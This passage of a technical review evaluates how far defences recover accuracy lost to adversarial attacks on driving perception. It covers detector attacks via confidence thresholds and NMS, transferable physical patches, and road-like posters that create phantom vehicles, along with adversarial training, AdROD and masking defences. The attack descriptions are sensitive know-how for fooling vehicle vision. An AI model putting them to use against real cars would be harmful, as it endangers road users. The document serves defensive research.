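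For another part of the system, which predicts how other road users will move, Arnautovic and colleagues will base the target on what the best open-source methods achieve at the time of testing. A recovery target could likewise require a project to match the best published defence under the same attack. This would keep the target from becoming too easy as the field improves, but the project would not know at the start what it had to reach.

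ELSA's *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023), the research agenda of a European network on AI security, describes a benchmark for driving that has a different purpose. It compares models for segmentation and object detection, all trained on the same data, on four abilities:

- resisting natural disturbances such as sun glare, dirt on the sensor and bad weather
- working in unfamiliar settings, such as a new city or with a new camera
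- recognising that an object belongs to no known class
- estimating how uncertain their own predictions are

The agenda mentions physical and digital attacks as a danger to cars, but none of the four criteria covers them. The measures include ordinary accuracy and the area under the ROC curve, which for unknown objects is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen unknown object as less familiar than a randomly chosen known one. ELSA does plan to measure how much performance falls under deliberate manipulation for its other benchmark in the same area, on detecting malicious Android apps. This fall corresponds to the difference between clean and attacked accuracy. Measuring recovery would also require a score with a defence in place.

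These programmes therefore don't provide a figure for an acceptable recovery. AITHENA's numbers show what a project may expect of a detector that isn't under attack, and a recovery target could be based on them. If a detector just meets the mAP target of 0.7 and an attack lowers its mAP to 0.2, recovering 80% of the loss would require a defended mAP of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

### The case for a recovery target

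A recovery target puts different tasks on one scale. A project that works on detection, segmentation and depth has scores in mAP, mIoU and metres, which nobody can average or compare directly. The recovered share expresses each result as the fraction of the attack's damage that the defence repaired. Researchers can then see, for example, that a defence repairs most of the damage to segmentation but little of the damage to depth estimates.

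A recovery target also adjusts for the network and the dataset. Suppose a funder asks for an mAP of 0.6 under attack. A detector that scores 0.9 on clean images could lose a third of its accuracy and still pass, while one that scores 0.5 on a harder dataset could fail even with a perfect defence. A target of 75% recovery accounts for these different starting points. This is useful at the beginning of a project, when the researchers may not yet have chosen the final network.

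A recovery target lets reviewers check at the end of a project whether it succeeded. One of GuardAI's stated objectives is to improve the robustness of AI algorithms on small onboard computers against adversarial attacks. Almost any improvement would meet that objective. If the project set a percentage of lost accuracy to recover, a dataset and a set of attacks at the start, outside reviewers could rerun the test. They could also compare the result with that of a later project that used the same test.

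Recoveries of the same percentage can differ in value. Recovering 75% of the accuracy lost in recognising parked cars is less urgent than recovering 75% of the accuracy lost in detecting pedestrians on the road. The percentage is relative to the accuracy lost, so it can be the same for a small loss and a large one. A funder who cares about the remaining risk also needs the accuracy scores themselves.

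### Objections and remedies

**A weak attack makes recovery easy.** An attack that ruins the undefended network may still be a weak test of the defence. This happens when researchers optimise the attack against the network alone and add the defence afterward. The recovered share then looks excellent, but nobody has tried to get past the defence. Making such an attack more damaging to the undefended network can even raise the recovered share. With a clean accuracy of 90% and a defended accuracy of 60%, the share rises from 50% to 67% if the undefended network's accuracy under attack drops from 30% to zero.

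The recovered share depends just as much on the kind of attack. Pikoulis and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with one trained on PGD attacks. The ordinary classifier scored 93.8% on clean images and 0% under both PGD and CW, an attack that searches for a very small overall change that fools the network. The PGD-trained classifier scored 54.2% under PGD, a recovered share of 58%, but only 7.2% under CW, a recovered share of 8%. A project could meet or miss a 50% target with this classifier, depending on which attack it chose.

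Even an attack designed for a particular defence can fail for reasons other than the defence's robustness. VisionGuard, a purifier in the same report that removes attacks from images before classification, kept 78.4% accuracy on photographs of faces under an adaptive attack, compared with 55.7% for an older purifier. Pikoulis and colleagues attribute the difference to VisionGuard's fixed sequence of processing steps, which they say hides the gradients from the attack. The higher score is therefore less convincing, since a query attack might still succeed. ELSA warns that tests of this type usually overestimate robustness and sometimes fail without anyone noticing. Its researchers have developed debugging tools to find common failures, such as an attack whose optimisation has stopped working.

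A recovery target should name several attacks, including one designed to defeat the specific defence being tested and one that needs no gradients. The defence should be judged by its lowest accuracy across these attacks, because an average would let good results against easy attacks offset a failure against a hard one.

The recovered share does not measure how a defence affects accuracy on unattacked images. On aerial photographs, VisionGuard raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 63.0%, a recovered share of 72%, but it lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 87.1% to 70.9%. At these rates, the defence would cause more errors than it prevents unless attackers tampered with at least a fifth of the photographs. It could still be worthwhile below that level, since an attacker may choose the moment when an error does the most harm, but a car that misreads many more ordinary images also carries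 a risk.

The loss of clean accuracy can even improve the reported result if researchers use the wrong baseline. If they use the defended system's clean accuracy, 70.9%, instead of the original network's, VisionGuard's recovered share rises from 72% to 89%, although the defence is the same. A target should therefore always use the undefended network's clean accuracy as the baseline, and set a separate limit on how far the defence may lower clean accuracy.

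The source of the correct answers can also hide errors. In tests of a lidar defence on a real vehicle, Pikoulis and colleagues treated the segmentation network's own predictions on clean data as correct. The network therefore scores 100% on clean data by definition, and a full recovery would mean only that it had returned to its earlier output, including any mistakes. This is practical for road tests without labelled data, but the result should not count toward the same target as one based on human labels.

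An average score can hide poor recovery on pedestrians. Suppose a segmentation network has five classes, each with an IoU of 0.90 on clean images and 0.30 under attack. A defence restores road, pavement, vehicles and sky to 0.90, but pedestrians only to 0.40. The mean IoU is then 0.80, so the recovered share is 83% overall but 17% for pedestrians. Reporting each class separately reveals this gap, and setting a minimum recovery for pedestrians and cyclists prevents a project from passing because of its road and sky scores. A score that pools all pixels can still hide the network's failure to detect small objects, so the project also needs to count how many individual pedestrians the network finds.

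No set of image scores fully solves this problem. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues point out that attacks can affect safety and real-world performance in ways that fixed benchmarks rarely capture. ELSA similarly criticises the habit of testing an AI component without the rest of the system. A recovery target for perception can specify which objects the network must find again, but showing that the car then brakes in time requires a driving test.

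The recovered share is unstable when the attack lowers accuracy only slightly. If clean accuracy is 90%, attacked accuracy 88% and defended accuracy 89%, the recovered share is 50%. A one-point change in defended accuracy, which could come from the choice of test images, would move the recovered share to 0% or 100%. If the attack lowers accuracy to 30% instead, the same change moves the recovered share by less than two percentage points.

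Averaging recovered shares over several attacks can make the overall result unstable too. Suppose one attack causes a loss of 60 points, of which the defence recovers 48, and another causes a loss of 2 points, which the defence increases to 3. The recovered shares are 80% and −50%, which average 15%. Dividing the total points recovered by the total points lost instead gives 47 out of 62, or 76%. A project can avoid the problem by requiring a minimum initial loss before it calculates a recovered share, and by reporting the accuracy scores and their margins of error alongside it.

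**The defence may be too slow.** The formula has no time limit. The older purifier in the VisionGuard comparison took 4.7 seconds to process one tiny CIFAR-10 photograph on a small onboard computer. A car at 36 km/h travels 47 metres in that time. A target for driving must therefore also include a processing speed, measured with the defence running on hardware that could go into a car.

### What a well-specified target must state

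ELSA argues that researchers can make well-defined statements about robustness only after they have defined the threat. For a recovery target, this means fixing the attacks and all the other conditions before the test. A complete target for a segmentation project might look like this, with thresholds chosen only as an illustration:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Data and labels | Cityscapes validation images, with human annotations |
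| Network and clean accuracy | a named, undefended network with a clean mIoU of 0.80 |
| Attacks | PGD with a budget of 8/255, 100 steps and 5 random starts, plus a query attack with a fixed number of queries |
| Attacker's knowledge | PGD has full access to the network and the defence, and the query attack sees only the outputs of the defended system |
| Initial loss | at least 0.40 mIoU |
| Required recovery | a recovered share of at least 75% under the attack that leaves the lowest defended mIoU |
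| Pedestrians and cyclists | a recovered share of at least 75% for each class |
| Loss on clean images | at most 0.02 mIoU |
| Speed | at least 10 images per second on the car's computer |

If the attacks lower this network's mIoU to 0.20, the defended system has to reach 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.65 under attack, and at least 0.78 on clean images.

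## Object detection under attack

A detector predicts how many objects an image contains, where each one is and what it is. An attacker can corrupt any of these predictions, and a defence may restore one while leaving another wrong. The recovered accuracy therefore depends on which error the attacker aims for and on how strong the attack is.

### From candidate boxes to a list of objects

Most detectors have a backbone and a head. The backbone is a network that turns the image into a grid of features, and developers usually train it first to classify photographs. The head uses these features to propose many more boxes than there are objects. One-stage detectors such as YOLO score all these boxes in a single pass, while two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first select promising regions and then classify them.

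In YOLO, each candidate has coordinates, a score for every class, and an objectness score for how likely the box is to contain any object at all. The confidence is the objectness multiplied by the highest class score. The detector deletes candidates whose confidence is below a threshold, such as 0.3. An attacker can change the outcome at this step in several ways:

| Attack | Objectness | Highest class score | Confidence | Output |
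|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | pedestrian, 0.95 | 0.86 | pedestrian |
| Vanishing | 0.30 | pedestrian, 0.95 | 0.29 | nothing |
| Mislabelling | 0.90 | litter bin, 0.80 | 0.72 | litter bin |
| Invention, on an empty stretch of road | 0.70 | vehicle, 0.90 | 0.63 | phantom vehicle |

The vanishing attack in this example leaves the class score untouched. It only has to push the confidence just below the threshold.

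Several candidate boxes usually remain around each real object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the most confident box, deletes every box whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold, such as 0.4, and repeats this with the boxes that are left.

An attacker can use NMS to move a box, as the attack called ShiftAttack does. Suppose two candidate boxes are the same size, each 40 pixels wide. One fits the pedestrian exactly and has a confidence of 0.86. The other lies 15 pixels to the side and has a confidence of 0.60. Their IoU is 0.45, which is high enough for NMS to delete the second box. If the attack raises the second box's confidence to 0.90, NMS deletes the accurate box instead. The remaining box has an IoU of 0.45 with the true one, so a benchmark that requires 0.5 counts a missed pedestrian and a false detection.

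Other attacks stop NMS from removing duplicates. Daedalus shrinks the candidate boxes until they no longer overlap, which fills the output with false objects. PhantomSponges adds so many false candidates that NMS also takes longer, delaying the detector's output. DETR, a transformer-based detector, predicts a set of objects directly and needs no NMS, but attackers can still corrupt the classes and boxes it predicts.

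mAP mixes all these errors together. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) adds two scores that separate them. APloc is average precision with all classes merged into one, so it falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones, but not when it mislabels an object. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the fraction of real objects that the detector finds and labels correctly. EBAD, a mislabelling attack, reduced YOLOv3's CSR by 51% of its clean value and its APloc by only 20%. OSFD, an attack that aims for any kind of error, reduced CSR by 70% and APloc by 94%.

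### Adversarial training and the backbone

Zhang and Wang introduced adversarial training for detectors in 2019. A detector's loss has one part for wrong classes and another for badly placed boxes. For each object, their attack raises whichever part is larger, and the detector then trains on the attacked images.

*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) retested this method and two later ones with a stronger attack. Earlier evaluations had used FGSM, and PGD with steps as large as the whole budget. The new attack used 20 steps of a quarter of the budget each, with full access to the defended detector. One of the later methods, AARD, had a reported mAP of 41.5% at a budget of 8/255 on VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. With smaller steps and the same budget, the published model scored 0.7%, less than the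 1.3% of an undefended detector. AARD relies on a component that distinguishes attacked images from clean ones, and this component only worked for large perturbations.

The other two methods resisted the attack, but no better than plain adversarial training. All three started from a backbone trained on clean photographs and used attacked images only in the detection training, which on VOC has 16,551 images. Li and colleagues instead started from a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet. They then trained the whole detector on attacked images, changing the backbone at a tenth of the usual learning rate to preserve its robustness. They reused gradients to keep the amount of computation close to that of ordinary training.

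The results below are for Faster R-CNN on VOC with a perturbation limit of 8/255. One attack raises only the class loss, and the other raises only the box loss. The shares of accuracy recovered are calculated from the published scores, with the ordinary detector as the baseline.

| Training | Clean mAP | mAP under class attack | Recovered share | mAP under box attack | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
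| Ordinary | 80.4% | 0.1% | | 0.2% | |
| Zhang and Wang's method | 60.0% | 18.2% | 23% | 39.7% | 49% |
| Plain adversarial training, ordinary backbone | 58.5% | 19.0% | 24% | 40.3% | 50% |
| Plain adversarial training, robust backbone | 69.7% | 32.2% | 40% | 51.8% | 64% |

The robust backbone also helped on clean images, roughly halving the loss of clean mAP. The low learning rate was essential. With the same backbone and optimiser but the usual learning rate, mAP under the class attack was only 21.2%, so the detection training seems to have erased most of the backbone's robustness.

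The detection head mattered much less than the backbone. On COCO, a larger dataset with 80 classes, Li and colleagues trained three detectors with very different heads but the same type of backbone. Under the class attack at a budget of 4/255, the recovered shares were 41% for Faster R-CNN, 40% for FCOS and 45% for DN-DETR. Replacing Faster R-CNN's backbone with a newer design, ConvNeXt-T, raised its mAP under attack from 25.5% to 32.4%. Moving some computation from the head to the backbone raised it by almost another point without slowing the detector down.

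The three detectors still did poorly on small objects under attack. They scored 5 to 6% on these, compared with 22 to 27% on large objects, using a stricter score that averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. This is a concern for driving because a distant pedestrian covers few pixels. However, VOC and COCO are not driving datasets, so a car's detector could score differently.

### The CEA List benchmark

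Results from different papers are hard to compare because researchers use different detectors, images and budgets. Winter and colleagues, who work at the French research institute CEA List, built a common test. It covers seven detectors, all trained on COCO and tested on VOC, and four attacks that change the whole image:

- **CAA** mislabels objects and uses knowledge of which objects usually appear together. The attacker computes it on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN at once.
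- **EBAD** also mislabels objects. It combines several known detectors and adjusts the attack by querying a victim model for its loss.
- **OSFD** distorts the features that a detector depends on most, and causes errors of any kind.
- **PhantomSponges** invents objects, using one perturbation for every image.

The benchmark leaves out patches, which place different demands on the attacker. It also has no attack that only makes detectors miss objects, because no recent one had public code. The AFOG attack failed an early check. It cut DETR's mAP to 13% at the image size used during the attack, but mAP rose back to 67% after the researchers resized the images to their original dimensions.

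The published budgets were not comparable because ε means something different in each attack. In EBAD it limits the total change to a colour value, while in CAA it limits the change at each step, so a CAA attack with ε = 10 changed some values by more than 40. Winter and colleagues therefore compared the attacked images with the originals using LPIPS, a score based on how differently an image-recognition network represents two images. LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. The researchers informally judged changes scoring below 0.2 to be hardly noticeable and those above 0.3 to be visible.

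| Attack | Largest change to a colour value, average | LPIPS | Fall in YOLOv3's mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, ε = 10 | 44 | 0.13 | 84% |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56 | 0.31 | 92% |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30 | 0.40 | 75% |
| OSFD | 7 | 0.20 | 91% |
| PhantomSponges | 90 | 0.23 | 16% |

The falls in mAP are relative to the clean mAP, and the table's EBAD and OSFD attacks were made on YOLOv3. LPIPS shows how much visible change each attack needs to do its damage, though measuring it does not give the attacks equal budgets. OSFD lowered mAP more than EBAD with half the LPIPS, but it is slow, taking 44 seconds per image.

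### Transfer to transformer detectors

Winter and colleagues then tested how well the attacks worked on other detectors. The table gives the fall in mAP relative to each detector's clean score. All the results are for transferred attacks except the 99% for Mask R-CNN, which comes from a white-box attack on that same detector:

| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | EBAD made on YOLOv3 | OSFD made on YOLOv3 | OSFD made on Mask R-CNN |
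|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9% | 39% | 93% | 89% |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 54% | 90% | 90% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9% | 17% | 86% | 99% |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5% | 12% | 84% | 76% |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6% | 5% | 27% | 40% |

Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors. Their results support this for DINO but not for transformers in general. DETR also uses a transformer, and OSFD reduced its mAP by about 90%. Mask R-CNN, which had a transformer backbone in their tests, lost 86% of its mAP to an attack made on YOLOv3. YOLOX, which is convolutional, resisted EBAD better than DETR or Mask R-CNN did.

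The backbone may explain more than the detector type. DETR uses a convolutional ResNet, as do several easily fooled detectors. The most damaging attack on DINO was made using Mask R-CNN, whose backbone is a smaller version of DINO's. Li and colleagues also found that, among adversarially trained detectors, attacks transferred more easily between different heads on the same backbone than between different backbones. DINO's good results in the benchmark come entirely from attacks made using other models. An attacker with access to DINO, or to a model with a similar backbone, could do more damage.

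### Training on a mixture of strong attacks

For the defence experiments, Winter and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on attacked VOC images. The best results came from a mixture of 75% OSFD images and 25% EBAD images with ε = 50, a setting that distorts the picture severely. These are the mAP scores for YOLOv3:

| Test images | No defence | Trained on OSFD | Trained on EBAD, ε = 50 | Trained on the mixture | Recovered share, mixture |
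|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.8% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 73.0% | |
| OSFD | 6.6% | 69.1% | 49.4% | 68.9% | 90% |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 18.1% | 53.5% | 66.0% | 64.8% | 81% |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 6.0% | 65.1% | 66.8% | 69.6% | 91% |
| PhantomSponges | 63.7% | 65.4% | 64.7% | 67.4% | 31% |

Detectors trained on only OSFD or only EBAD were weaker against the other attack. OSFD disturbs both the location and the class of objects, while EBAD mainly changes the class, so a detector trained on both has to resist both kinds of error. This detector came within about a point of the specialised detector on each attack. It was also better than either specialised detector against CAA, which was not in its training data, and beat a detector trained on CAA (66.3%). This suggests that it learned something more general than how to resist the two attacks it had trained on.

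The strength of the training attack also mattered. A detector trained on EBAD with ε = 10 scored only 39.3% when tested with ε = 50. Mixing clean images with the attacked ones brought little benefit. Attacking only a quarter of the training images with CAA raised clean mAP by two points but reduced mAP under OSFD from 53.0% to 23.0%.

Training on the mixture gave little protection against PhantomSponges, which makes the detector report objects that aren't there. It recovered less than a third of the lost accuracy, whereas training on PhantomSponges itself recovered 77%. The attack had reduced accuracy by only 12 points, so these percentages are less stable than the others.

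For Faster R-CNN, the same mixture recovered 82% of the loss under OSFD made on that detector, 68% under EBAD with ε = 50 and 86% under CAA with ε = 30. These are roughly double the 40% in the tests by Li and colleagues, even though most of the attacks change the images much more. One reason is that the undefended detectors had never trained on VOC. Fine-tuning YOLOv3 on clean VOC images alone raised its mAP under EBAD with ε = 10 from 22.0% to 48.7%, recovering half of the loss.

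How the attacks were made probably matters more. Li and colleagues computed every test attack against the defended detector. Winter and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed theirs after retraining. If they reused images made against the original detectors, their results show resistance to transferred attacks, and a new white-box attack could remove much of the 80 to 90% recovery. The 40% figure better indicates what adversarial training achieves against an attacker who knows the defended detector.

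### Patches that fool several detectors

An attacker usually cannot optimise a printed patch on the detector in the target car, so a patch made using other detectors has to transfer to it. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvAD, an attack that optimises one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. AdvAD adjusts the weight of each detector during optimisation so that neither dominates. It also blanks out random parts of the patch so that the effect does not depend on one small area.

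A patch in the middle of an object hides part of it even without an adversarial pattern, so the researchers compared AdvAD with a plain grey patch. On COCO, SSD, which was not used in the optimisation, had an mAP of 56.9% with the grey patch. The AdvAD patch reduced this to 32.1%, and an older patch optimised only on YOLOv5 reduced it to 37.5%. For the two detectors used in the optimisation, mAP fell from 58.9% with the grey patch to 23.6% with AdvAD for YOLOv5, and from 47.0% to 29.3% for Faster R-CNN.

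The changing weights contributed almost nothing, since SSD scored 32.2% without them. Zhu and colleagues also placed patches in the CARLA driving simulator and photographed printed ones, but they show only example images of the results. They did not test any defences.

### AdROD: a different detector for every frame

A patch that transfers can still fail if the detector keeps changing. *AdROD*, a defence by Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), therefore generates new detectors while the car is driving. It uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Each new set of random input numbers produces a different detector.

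A standard hypernetwork for a small YOLO model needs 635 million parameters, many times more than the detector itself. AdROD instead generates a small correction to each layer of an existing detector:

Θ′ = Θ + BA

Here Θ holds the original weights, and B and A are two narrow matrices. For a layer with 256 × 512 weights, a full replacement would take 131,072 numbers. AdROD uses four columns for B and four rows for A, so the two matrices need only 4 × (256 + 512) = 3,072. Using these smaller matrices cut the hypernetwork to about 10 million parameters.

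Detectors with different weights can still share a weakness, so the same random numbers also set the order in which pixels are shuffled within each 4 × 4 block. Each generated detector learns to process images shuffled in its own order, which means the patch's pattern is different for every detector. In a test with patched stop signs, varied weights alone lowered the ASR from 73% to 61%, shuffling alone lowered it to 50%, and both together lowered it to 20%. The training uses only clean images, so it does not depend on a particular kind of patch.

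The first version, AdROD-I, runs ten generated detectors on every frame. It keeps their confident detections and a few uncertain ones whose objectness scores differ most across the detectors. A patch typically hides an object from only some of the detectors, while ordinary false detections tend to get similar scores from all ten. AdROD-I then merges these detections with those of the original detector. Its mAP on clean COCO images was 54.1%, compared with 56.2% for the original detector alone. It ran at only 5.4 frames per second on an onboard computer.

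AdROD-II saves time by running only the original detector until a tracked object suddenly disappears. A Kalman filter, a standard method for predicting motion, estimates where each object should appear next. Objects leaving the scene usually shrink or slide out of view gradually, so if one disappears abruptly, AdROD-II keeps predicting its position for three frames. If the original detector hasn't found the object again by then, AdROD-II generates new detectors one at a time until they find it near its predicted position. AdROD-II ran at 68.7 frames per second without an attack and at 13.9 on average under attack.

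At 10 frames per second, a car travelling at 36 km/h covers 3 metres during the three-frame delay. AdROD-II also cannot react to an object that the patch has hidden from the start, because it never began tracking that object. This problem did not arise in an outdoor test with a printed patch on a stop sign, because the patch had no effect beyond 12 metres. The patch hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in all frames between 8 and 4 metres. Over the whole approach, the average ASR was 2.5% with AdROD-I and 5.8% with AdROD-II.

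Recordings from a vehicle moving at 20 km/h gave weaker results. The camera had a wide field of view, which made the sign smaller in the image. The more effective of two patches had an attack success rate of 76% without a defence, 31% with AdROD-I and 35% with AdROD-II. In simulated approaches to a stop sign, both versions stopped the car every time at up to 35 km/h, but AdROD-II occasionally missed the sign at 40 km/h because it had too few frames to track it. All these tests used research detectors, not the sign recognition in commercial cars.

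Wu and colleagues compared AdROD-I with five other defences and with adversarial training on patched stop signs. JPEG compression and local gradient smoothing (LGS) blur the patch's fine detail. SAC and Jedi locate the patch and fill in the area, as SaliSAM does. ObjectSeeker, a certified defence, runs the detector many times with different parts of the image masked. These are the success rates of some of the attacks, with patches added digitally:

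| Defence | Stop sign | Stop sign, smooth patch | Person, rectangular patch | Traffic light, wide patch | Car, fixed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 38% | 69% | 73% | 91% |
| JPEG | 75% | 36% | 67% | 77% | 90% |
| LGS | 52% | 41% | 56% | 35% | 65% |
| SAC | 73% | 38% | 64% | 13% | 64% |
| Jedi | 66% | 48% | 59% | 55% | 88% |
| ObjectSeeker | 65% | 29% | 52% | 51% | 91% |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 19% | 9% | 68% | 48% | 61% |
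| AdROD-I | 20% | 15% | 17% | 20% | 25% |

Adversarial training was slightly better than AdROD-I on stop signs, the objects used in its training, but gave almost no protection to the detection of people. SAC worked well against the traffic-light patch but hardly at all against several others. Jedi, which searches for areas with a lot of irregular detail, made the attack with the smooth patch more successful. AdROD-I was first or second in every case.

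The researchers also designed adaptive attacks. Attackers who knew everything about the defence except the random numbers raised the ASR on stop signs from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. An attack that also tried to make the generated detectors agree was no more successful. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because attackers who optimised the patch on ten generated detectors did worse than those who used two (15.3% against 25.7%), although ten should represent the defence better. The search may have worked less well on the harder problem, and a better one could succeed more often.

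### Posters that create a ghost vehicle

AdROD protects the detection of real objects but does not stop attacks that make a detector report objects that aren't there. A poster on the road can be enough to make a car brake for no reason, without the attacker touching another vehicle or a sign. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) presents AdvRoad, a method for making such posters look like ordinary road surface. AdvRoad targets 3D detectors, which combine images from several cameras and place each object at a position in metres around the car.

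AdvRoad works in two stages. In the first, a generator learns to turn random numbers into 2-by-4-metre posters that look like real roads and make the detector report a vehicle. A second network checks the likeness by comparing the posters with more than 2,000 drone photographs of real roads. In the second stage, the attacker searches for the generator input that produces the most effective poster for a particular scene.

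On nuScenes images, adversarial posters 7 to 10 metres from the car had an attack success rate of 37% to 63% across six detectors. An attack counted as successful if the detector placed an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre. Posters with a random pattern succeeded in at most 8% of attempts, and posters with a picture of a real vehicle succeeded in 6% to 45%.

The highest ASR, 62.6% on a detector called BEVDet, includes detections with a confidence as low as 0.1, which a car's planner might ignore. The attacker also optimised the poster for each image in a second stage. Without that stage, the ASR was 23.4%, which may be closer to what someone could achieve with a poster printed in advance for an unfamiliar place. In physical tests with a camera and a detector trained for it, a printed poster produced a ghost vehicle in 49% of cases in sunlight, 28% in shade and 20% indoors.

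Posters also transferred better between detectors with the same backbone. Posters made on one version of BEVDet had an ASR of 25.5% on a related detector with the same backbone, and 10.5% on the same detector with a different backbone.

The road-like appearance makes the posters harder to remove. Wang and colleagues trained a small segmentation network to find the poster in the image and mask it before detection. They compared AdvRoad with AdvPoster, an earlier attack that uses a single, conspicuous pattern:

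| Defence of BEVDet | ASR of AdvPoster | ASR of AdvRoad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 62.6% |
| Masking the poster | 19.7% | 32.4% |
| Fine-tuning the detector on posters | under 2% | about 20% |

Masking prevented 78% of AdvPoster's successful attacks but only 48% of AdvRoad's. Fine-tuning the detector stopped nearly all of AdvPoster's attacks, which use a single pattern that the detector can learn to ignore, whereas AdvRoad can generate many different posters. A defence tested only against AdvPoster would therefore look much stronger than it is.

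### The range of recovery

The results for perturbations spread over the whole image and for patches use different measures. The figures for patches below are relative reductions in ASR, calculated from the published rates:

| Type of attack | Defence and test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image, computed against the defended detector | Robust backbone and adversarial training, 4/255 or 8/255 | 40 to 45% of lost mAP recovered under the class attack, 64% under the box attack |
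| Whole image, CEA List attacks that disturb classes or locations | Training on the mixture, strongest settings | 68 to 91% of lost mAP recovered |
| Whole image, invented objects | Training on the mixture | 21 to 31% of lost mAP recovered |
| Patches that hide objects, added digitally | AdROD-I | ASR reduced by 59 to 85% |
| Patches that hide a stop sign, filmed from a moving vehicle | AdROD-I and AdROD-II | ASR reduced by 52 to 70% |
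| Road-style posters that invent a vehicle | Masking or fine-tuning | ASR reduced by 48 to about 68% |

Only the first row strictly describes faint perturbations, because several of the CEA List attacks are plainly visible. The reductions in ASR are not shares of lost accuracy recovered, since each attempt concerns only one real or invented object. None of the three patch studies reports clean, attacked and defended mAP for the same images, so they don't show whether a patch defence would recover, say, 75% of the lost mAP.

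## Semantic segmentation under attack

A segmentation network labels every pixel, so an attacker has to change hundreds of thousands of labels with a single perturbation. Attacks borrowed from image classification do this inefficiently. Several defences looked strong only because researchers had tested them with such attacks, and much of their reported robustness disappeared under better attacks.

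### Why pixels that are already wrong get in the way

A Cityscapes image scaled down to 1,024 by 512 pixels still has 524,288 labels, one for each pixel. The obvious attack is to run FGSM or PGD on the average cross-entropy over all pixels. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which describes itself as the first rigorous evaluation of segmentation networks under attack, took this approach. According to *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026), early tests of this kind created a mistaken belief that segmentation networks are inherently more robust than classifiers.

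Cross-entropy keeps rising on pixels the network already gets wrong. Suppose an attack has lowered the correct label's probability for one pedestrian pixel to 0.001, so the network mislabels it. Lowering the probability further, to 0.0001, adds 2.3 to the loss but doesn't change the predicted label. Lowering the correct label's probability for a road pixel from 0.9 to 0.6 adds only 0.4, although it brings that pixel much closer to an error.

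The gradient has the same bias. Its size with respect to the network's raw score for the correct label is 1 − p, where p is the probability of that label. A pixel with p = 0.05 therefore influences the next step 19 times as much as a pixel with p = 0.95. This bias does not hinder an attack on a classifier, which succeeds once the single label is wrong. In segmentation, all pixels share one perturbation, so pixels that are already misclassified reduce the influence of those still classified correctly, and in the worst case they stop the attack from changing any more labels.

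### Reweighting the pixels

Newer attacks multiply each pixel's loss by a weight. SegPGD starts with only the correctly labelled pixels and gradually gives some weight to the wrong ones. CosPGD sets the weight by how similar the network's output for the pixel still is to its original output, which favours pixels where the network is confident. Masked cross-entropy is simpler and ignores the wrong pixels altogether. However, a later step can then return these pixels to the correct label without penalty, so they may switch back and forth between wrong and correct labels.

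TsallisPGD replaces cross-entropy with a loss that has an adjustable parameter, q:

L_q(p) = (1 − p^(1−q)) ÷ (1 − q)

As q approaches 1, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For any other q, its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^(1−q). With q = −1, for example, the weight is p²:

| Pixel | p | Influence with cross-entropy, 1 − p | Weight, p² | Influence with q = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
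| Middle of the road | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Edge of a pedestrian | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.144 |
| Already mislabelled | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.002 |

The mislabelled pixel now has almost no influence, and the attack concentrates on the pedestrian's edge, where the label is still correct but not secure. A pixel's influence peaks at p = (1 − q) ÷ (2 − q), which is 0.67 for q = −1 and 0.75 for q = −2. Matyasko and colleagues found that no single q worked best for every network, dataset and budget. TsallisPGD therefore raises q steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack, focusing first on fairly confident pixels and ending with ordinary cross-entropy.

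They compared the attacks by running each for 300 steps on networks that other researchers had adversarially trained. The table gives two of the results. DDC-AT is a training method that mixes clean and attacked images. The VOC network started from a robust backbone.

| Attack | mIoU, DDC-AT on Cityscapes, 0.5/255 | mIoU, robust backbone on VOC, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 75.2% |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 20.0% | 23.2% |
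| SegPGD | 18.3% | 11.6% |
| CosPGD | 14.0% | 12.6% |
| PGD with masked cross-entropy | 13.9% | 10.1% |
| TsallisPGD | 14.1% | 9.7% |

TsallisPGD had the best average rank by mIoU across 21 combinations of network, dataset and budget, at 1.57, ahead of CosPGD at 2.57. It is much stronger than plain cross-entropy, but the best earlier attacks are nearly as strong. On Cityscapes, it tied for the lowest mIoU twice but never had the lowest alone.

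Different values of q also fool the network on different images. On the VOC network, running the attack with several fixed values and keeping the most damaging results lowered mIoU to 7.3%, compared with 9.7% for TsallisPGD alone.

### Robustness that disappeared under harder tests

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, combined three attacks into the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA). Two target pixel accuracy, one with masked cross-entropy and the other with a loss that levels off once a pixel is clearly misclassified. The third targets mIoU and gives more weight to pixels of rare classes. Each attack starts with twice the permitted budget and then shrinks the perturbation in two stages, which helps when the search gets stuck.

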